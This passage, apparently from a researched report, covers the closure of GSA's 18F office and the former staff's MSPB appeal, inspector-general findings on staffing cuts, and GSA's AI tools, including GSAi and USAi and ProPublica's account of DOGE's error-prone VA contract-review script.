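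They asked for the records at least three times in the first week of March. On April 23 they received an unsigned email from GSA's layoff team saying that GSA had used "liquidation provisions, where there is no consideration given to retention standing." Ranking employees makes no difference if everyone in an area loses their job at once, but that reasoning holds only if GSA was entitled to draw the area so narrowly. If the area had included the rest of TTS, some of 18F's staff might have outranked people who stayed. GSA said publicly that it had followed its own rules and those of the government's personnel office.

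Within about thirty days of the layoff notices, according to the appeal, the Federal Acquisition Service advertised jobs similar to some it had just abolished. This could be the most damaging allegation if the former staff can prove it. In a 1984 case they cite, the MSPB rejected an agency's claim that it had too little work, partly because the agency was creating positions in the same division during the layoff. However, GSA gave a different reason for its layoffs, and the appeal does not specify which jobs were advertised or how closely their duties matched those of the abolished jobs.

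The former staff also argue that the White House and DOGE had no authority to order the layoffs, because federal rules leave that decision to each agency. They cite a preliminary ruling from that month, in which a federal judge in California reached a similar conclusion about the wider cuts. The Supreme Court put that ruling on hold in July 2025.

The case has moved slowly. When the former staff filed it, Trump had recently fired the MSPB's chair, and the board had only one member, too few to vote on petitions for review. An administrative judge could still hear the appeal first. The former staff asked the judge to treat it as a class action, since GSA had laid everyone off on the same day with the same memo.

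*Assessing the MSPB's approach to class actions in the first six months* (2025), published by Federal Worker Rights, a site run by lawyers who represent federal employees, reported that the MSPB had turned down every request for class status in a reduction in force, once within a day of filing. The board refused even in the case of the US Agency for International Development, where the administration had eliminated the whole agency. Its orders said that such cases involve personal information, that they usually require a look at each employee's record, and that a judge can group individual appeals together instead. The lawyers replied that individual records are irrelevant if an agency never ranked anyone, which is very close to what happened at 18F, by GSA's own account.

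On March 1, 2026, a year after the closure, 18F's former staff wrote that their appeal was still pending and warned that the administration was trying to stop the MSPB from hearing certain appeals (18F, 2026). Two weeks later, lawyers at Federal Worker Rights said they knew of no MSPB ruling on any of the administration's reductions in force (*MSPB update*, 2026). No decision in the 18F case has surfaced since, although the board does not publish its dockets. Even without class status, the former staff could pursue their claims individually or in groups.

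### The inspector general on the cuts

In an October 2025 assessment, the inspector general wrote that GSA made widespread staff cuts "before it had effective reorganization plans in place." The February 11 order had told agencies to prepare such plans so that they could still do the work the law required after the cuts. The inspector general did not take a position on whether GSA should have closed 18F.

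Most of the resulting problems were outside TTS. On one construction project, GSA's entire team left, and the contractor contacted the inspector general's auditors because it had no one else to call. One region lost 56% of its leasing staff while its leasing work grew by 37%. Some companies waited up to five months for the Federal Acquisition Service to process changes to their contracts. GSA's internal IT office, which lost 40% of its staff, asked for another year to fix security weaknesses in the agency's automation program, although GSA planned to automate more of its work.

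The inspector general described more risk than actual damage at TTS, warning that with a third of its former staff and a history of weak controls, TTS might misspend money or serve its client agencies badly. GSA OIG's *Semiannual Report to the Congress* (2026) repeated the warning in March, when lawsuits and leadership changes were still delaying much of GSA's reorganization.

GSA OIG's *Fiscal Year 2026 Audit Plan* also included an audit of whether TTS had followed the rules and the terms of 18F's agreements with agencies when it closed them out. When 18F closed, it had work under way for the Justice Department and on the National Weather Service's website, and its former staff say that agencies had already funded many of their projects. The fiscal year ended on September 30, 2026, but GSA OIG's *Audit Reports* and its later listings, which run to November 10, do not include the audit. Without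 it, there is no independent figure for what the closure saved or what the unfinished work cost.

### New directors and new hiring

Shedd was director for about a year. In February 2026 Greg Barbaccia, the federal chief information officer, took over TTS. Sam Corcos, who had come to the Treasury Department with DOGE, replaced Barbaccia in August.

By early 2026 the administration was trying to recruit technologists again. 18F's former staff took this as proof that closing their office "was not about efficiency," but the administration could want more engineers without wanting a consultancy that charged other agencies by the hour. A GSA official told FedScoop in March 2025 that TTS should be a smaller team, building only the products that made sense to build inside government. But some of 18F's engineers had been building such products, and by the time the new recruiting began, many of them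 had taken jobs with state and local governments, nonprofits and technology companies.

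## The GSAi chatbot and the use of AI to review contracts

About three weeks after closing 18F, GSA gave all its employees a chatbot called GSAi. FedScoop's *GSA debuts new generative AI tool for workers* described fears that DOGE would use AI to monitor federal workers or to replace those the government was laying off. But GSA had been working toward a chatbot before DOGE arrived. According to *Inside GSA's AI Transformation*, the agency spent nearly a year testing public AI tools on non-sensitive tasks and found that a well-designed chatbot could help with 70% to 80% of common low-value tasks, such as summarizing documents.

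DOGE's main contribution seems to have been speed. *Elon Musk's DOGE is reportedly automating government tasks with an AI chatbot* (Nolan, 2025) cites WIRED's reporting that the tool had been in development for months and that DOGE greatly accelerated its release. About 150 GSA employees took part in a pilot in February 2025, and around 1,500 had access by early March. GSA opened the tool to everyone at the agency on March 20.

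### How GSAi worked

Staff from TTS and GSA's internal IT office built GSAi, the agency's own interface to commercial language models. GSA used a managed service for the models instead of running them itself. Users could choose between two Anthropic models, Claude 3.5 Haiku (the default) and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and Meta's Llama 3.2, according to Engadget's *DOGE has reportedly started rolling out a custom chatbot*. GSA wanted several suppliers to avoid depending on one company.

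An internal memo suggested that employees use GSAi to "draft emails, create talking points, summarize text, write code." A GSA official told FedScoop that GSAi was not for making official decisions, and that GSA had blocked the models from accessing its internal knowledge bases. GSA also built in controls meant to keep out personal and sensitive information. It logged what people typed but did not classify the conversations as federal records.

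The limits on sensitive information appear to have loosened within months. In October 2025, the GSA Office of Inspector General wrote that GSAi could "interact with and process controlled unclassified information," which is government information that is not secret but must be protected under government rules. At GSA, this includes sensitive details about buildings and some financial, legal and contractual information. The inspector general did not explain when or why this had changed, and no public explanation has turned up. It is also unclear from the wording whether GSA had approved this use or the tool was merely capable of it.

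### How much staff used it

The best evidence on usage comes from GSA's own evaluation, which analyzed the chatbot's logs for its first five weeks. In that time 3,959 employees tried it, or about 35% of the workforce. The median user entered six prompts. Only 2% of GSA's employees used it daily, and another 9% used it weekly. 82% of users never switched from the default model.

GSA also surveyed employees that May. A third of the 281 respondents named inaccurate content as a barrier to using the chatbot more, and a third named poor output quality. About half complained that it was not integrated into the tools they already used. Many also wanted clearer guidance on what they were allowed to use it for. Frequent users were more likely to answer the survey, so respondents were probably more enthusiastic about the chatbot than GSA's staff as a whole.

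In July 2025 Ehikian claimed that half of GSA's staff used the chatbot every day, but he gave no basis for the figure. Daily use would have had to grow 25-fold in about three months to reach that level. He may have been counting everyone who had ever tried the chatbot.

GSA has since published higher numbers, but they cover AI in general and don't show how many employees still chose GSAi. In June 2026 its deputy administrator, Michael Lynch, said that 70% of employees regularly used AI, up from 15% when the Trump administration began, according to FedManager's *GSA Reports Massive Jump in AI Use*. The increase is plausible because GSA had by then turned on Google's Gemini assistant across its email, documents and spreadsheets, which dealt with the complaint about integration.

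Lynch also credited AI with saving about 900,000 hours of work, 400,000 through automation and 500,000 through employees pointing out processes that GSA could streamline or drop. In Nextgov/FCW's *GSA's AI adoption is driving significant time savings, officials say* (2026), Lynch described employees realizing that a task "doesn't make any sense." Dropping a pointless task saves time with or without AI, so the 500,000 hours are weak evidence for the technology. Some of the automation may not be new, since GSA was already running an automation program in 2024.

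### What GSA has done with AI and contracts

WIRED reported that DOGE's eventual aim for GSAi was to "analyze contract and procurement data." That aim fits the central contract database that Shedd had proposed at the February 3 meeting. But the chatbot that GSA released in March could not do this because it was not connected to GSA's stored records.

The closest thing to Shedd's database in GSA's 2025 AI inventory is a pilot called the Content Management Analysis System, which extracts data from documents about technology purchases and lets staff search them in plain language. It is much narrower than a government-wide contract database, and GSA does not describe it as part of Shedd's plan.

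There is only indirect evidence that contracting officers used GSAi to help read contracts. They had access to it like everyone else, and summarizing text was one of the main uses that survey respondents reported, but the published results do not show whether any of that text came from contracts. Contract files often include prices and other information that GSA has to protect. If the rules on sensitive data kept officers from pasting in a real contract, the chatbot would have been of little use for reviewing one.

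GSA was also developing specialized tools for contracting work. These are the most relevant ones in the inventory, which GSA last updated in April 2026:

| Tool | Purpose | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| ASSIST Auto Copy and Summarize | Copy contract data from files into GSA's acquisition system, cutting up to an hour of data entry per contract by 80% | In development or acquisition |
| ASSIST ECF Autoclassification and Summary | Sort and summarize the 20 to 50 documents in an acquisition file | In development or acquisition |
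| SINSpector | Find products on GSA's online store that are prohibited or outside the scope of the seller's contract | In development or acquisition |
| Content Management Analysis System | Extract and search data from technology procurement documents | Pilot |
| Solicitation Review Tool | Flag requests for technology bids that may lack required compliance language | In use |
| Acquisition Analytics | Classify purchases by category so that managers can see total spending | In use |

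None of these tools is for deciding which existing contracts to cancel. The ones that read contract files were still being developed or piloted, and the two in use deal with bid requests and spending data. GSA listed staffing reductions among its reasons for wanting SINSpector.

The inventory is supposed to cover all of GSA's AI uses. The agency's chief AI officer, Zach Whitman, wrote that it had found none that were exempt (Whitman (2025), in *AI strategies and compliance plan*). But the inventory relies largely on each office reporting its own tools in response to an annual request. It could miss a short program written for a single review, like the one DOGE used to review contracts at another agency.

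### The Veterans Affairs script

In June 2025 ProPublica published an investigation of an AI script that DOGE had used to review contracts at the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA). The script was not a GSA tool, and there is no evidence that GSA used it. The VA review is still the best-documented case of DOGE using AI in this way, because ProPublica obtained both the code and the list of contracts the script flagged.

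Sahil Lavingia, a software engineer with no government or health care experience, started at the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) on March 17 and finished a first version of the contract-review tool the next day, using AI to help write the code. Trump had given agencies 30 days to review their contracts. Lavingia said VA had too many to review by hand in that time. He thought there were 90,000, but the department's figure was 76,000.

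The script ran each contract through a language model twice, first to extract basic details, including the contract number and total value, and then to decide whether the contract was "munchable," Lavingia's word for one that VA could cancel. Both times the model received only the first 10,000 characters, or about 2,500 words. Other OpenAI models could process more than fifty times as much, but Lavingia said he had to use an older one that VA already had under contract.

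In its first pass, the model put the value of about 1,100 contracts at $34 million each, when some were worth as little as $35,000. It sometimes had an outdated version of the contract or picked out an unrelated number. The script did not need a language model to find contract values, because the correct ones were available in public databases such as USASpending.

The instructions for the second pass were to spare contracts that directly supported patient care and flag services that VA's own staff could easily perform. They did not include information on how VA operates or which services the law requires. The model flagged internet service for VA offices as too far removed from patient care. It also flagged more than 500 contracts as work that VA could bring in-house, without information on whether VA had staff available to do it. The department was under a hiring freeze and planning to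 cut about 80,000 jobs.

In one case described in ProPublica's analysis of the prompts, the model failed to find any of the contract's details but flagged it for cancellation anyway, on the grounds that there was no evidence of "essential medical procedures or direct clinical support." The contract was for maintaining ceiling lifts, which staff use to move patients safely. ProPublica also found that whenever the instructions were revised to correct past errors, the aim was to make the model flag more contracts, and none of the corrections protected contracts it had wrongly flagged.

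A newer model that read whole contracts would avoid some of these mistakes, but it still could not tell from a contract alone whether a hospital had spare staff or could manage without a service. Cary Coglianese, a law professor who studies government use of AI, told ProPublica that such decisions take a sophisticated understanding of medical care and of how institutions are run.

Lavingia accepted much of the criticism, saying, "I would never recommend someone run my code and do what it says." He said that VA staff had later corrected the contract values and that nobody canceled a contract without human review. VA's press secretary, Pete Kasperowicz, called the review a "commonsense precedent" and said that contracting experts and senior staff reviewed each decision several times. The department also promised to have a backup plan before canceling services for veterans or work it could not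 do itself.

It is hard to judge how much protection the human review gave. Before Lavingia arrived, VA employees sometimes had only a few hours to defend a contract that DOGE wanted to cancel, and one email limited them to 255 characters. The script flagged more than 2,000 contracts, and ProPublica found that VA had canceled at least two dozen of them, including one to maintain a gene sequencing device used in cancer research. The script may not have caused these cancellations, since DOGE was already choosing contracts to cut before the script existed. ProPublica later reported that Senators Richard Blumenthal and Angus King had asked VA's inspector general to investigate.

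Lavingia published the code in late March, with Musk's approval, and said it would have been "cool" if the whole government had used it.

### Security warnings and safeguards

GSA's rules would require a review before anyone there used a script like Lavingia's. According to Whitman's plan, an AI Oversight Committee with members from across the agency reviews every request to use AI. A board of senior executives approves uses that could have a high impact, which also need an impact statement, an independent evaluation plan and results from tests under realistic conditions. Every AI system in regular operation needs a formal security authorization, and nobody may use sensitive data without explicit clearance.

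In an October 2025 assessment, the GSA Office of Inspector General wrote that the agency's AI work had "increased dramatically" in a year and warned GSA against creating new vulnerabilities and exposing its data to more cyberattacks. The office said GSA had to have robust security controls because both GSAi and Gemini could handle controlled unclassified information. It did not report any leaks from either tool.

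In April 2025, however, the inspector general's auditors found that every user of GSA's Google Drive, including contractors, could open blueprints of a high-profile federal building and a vendor's bank details. GSA has since enabled Gemini in Drive. If the assistant can search whatever its user can open, misfiled documents become much easier to find. GSA's IT office, which would have to prevent such exposure, was short of staff by then.

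Whitman's plan promises continuous monitoring of approved systems, but elsewhere says that GSA was still "evaluating" how to monitor generative AI. The strictest checks apply to high-impact uses, and GSA treats its general chatbot as low-risk. That classification is reasonable for drafting emails but less reassuring if an employee pastes in a contract and relies on the summary to make a decision.

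### From GSAi to USAi

In August 2025 GSA launched USAi for other agencies. Lynch described it as a scaled-up GSAi. GSA says it learned from the early chatbot that agencies also needed a way to connect models to their own software and a way for managers to see how staff were using the models. Two US Digital Corps fellows worked on the chat part of USAi.

USAi started with models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta. GSA tests models before adding them, and at launch it was still reviewing Grok, from Musk's company xAI, according to FedScoop. By April 2026 the platform also offered models from xAI, Amazon and Microsoft, as Nextgov/FCW's *GSA to require agencies to pay for USAi* (2026) reported.

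On February 27, 2026, GSA removed Anthropic from USAi after Trump ordered agencies to stop using the company's technology. A federal court in California paused the order on March 26, and GSA restored Anthropic's models, including in its own chatbot (GSA, 2026). Because GSA used several suppliers, it could remove one without shutting down the service.

USAi was free at first, funded by an account that receives money from Congress and payments from agencies. In April 2026 GSA announced it would start charging in fiscal 2027, which began on October 1. A spokesperson said the fees would help pay for security and growing demand. In September GSA's website listed the price as a "platform fee plus passthrough usage costs," according to FedScoop's *USAi is no longer free for federal agencies, website update says*. Agencies would therefore pay GSA for the platform and cover what the AI companies charge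 for usage. USAi's website says the free trial has ended and GSA is still setting the rates.

In FedScoop's *What do agencies get now that USAi isn't free?* (2026), Ryan Palmer, who leads the design of GSA's AI systems, argued that USAi is worth paying for because GSA does the "boring work" of buying, testing and authorizing models, which can take an agency months and which many agencies would otherwise repeat. This is a good argument for small agencies with few technical staff. Larger ones may prefer to buy models directly, especially since GSA's own OneGov discount agreements with AI companies make that cheaper. FedScoop's *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts* (October 2026) reported a 40% discount on Claude usage with no minimum purchase.

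The number of agencies using USAi grew from 15 in GSA's April budget request to 25 by June, and GSA planned to add 16 more. All of them joined while it was free, so these figures are weak evidence of how many will pay. TTS, which runs USAi, has also struggled to cover the costs of its other services with fees.

Some evidence suggests that GSA chose the models carefully. It ran reliability tests before awarding multi-year contracts for USAi, according to a summary of a GAO report in GovWin IQ's *Federal AI Investments in the FY 2027 Budget Request*. GAO still recommended that GSA and three other departments require staff to collect and share lessons from their AI purchases.

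It is harder to tell whether USAi has improved anyone's work. In February 2026, Whitman said "we owe the public some transparency" about whether it was succeeding, according to Nextgov/FCW's *GSA aims to publish results on USAi program, official says* (2026). GSA (2026) lists an evaluation as complete but says only that results are "coming soon."
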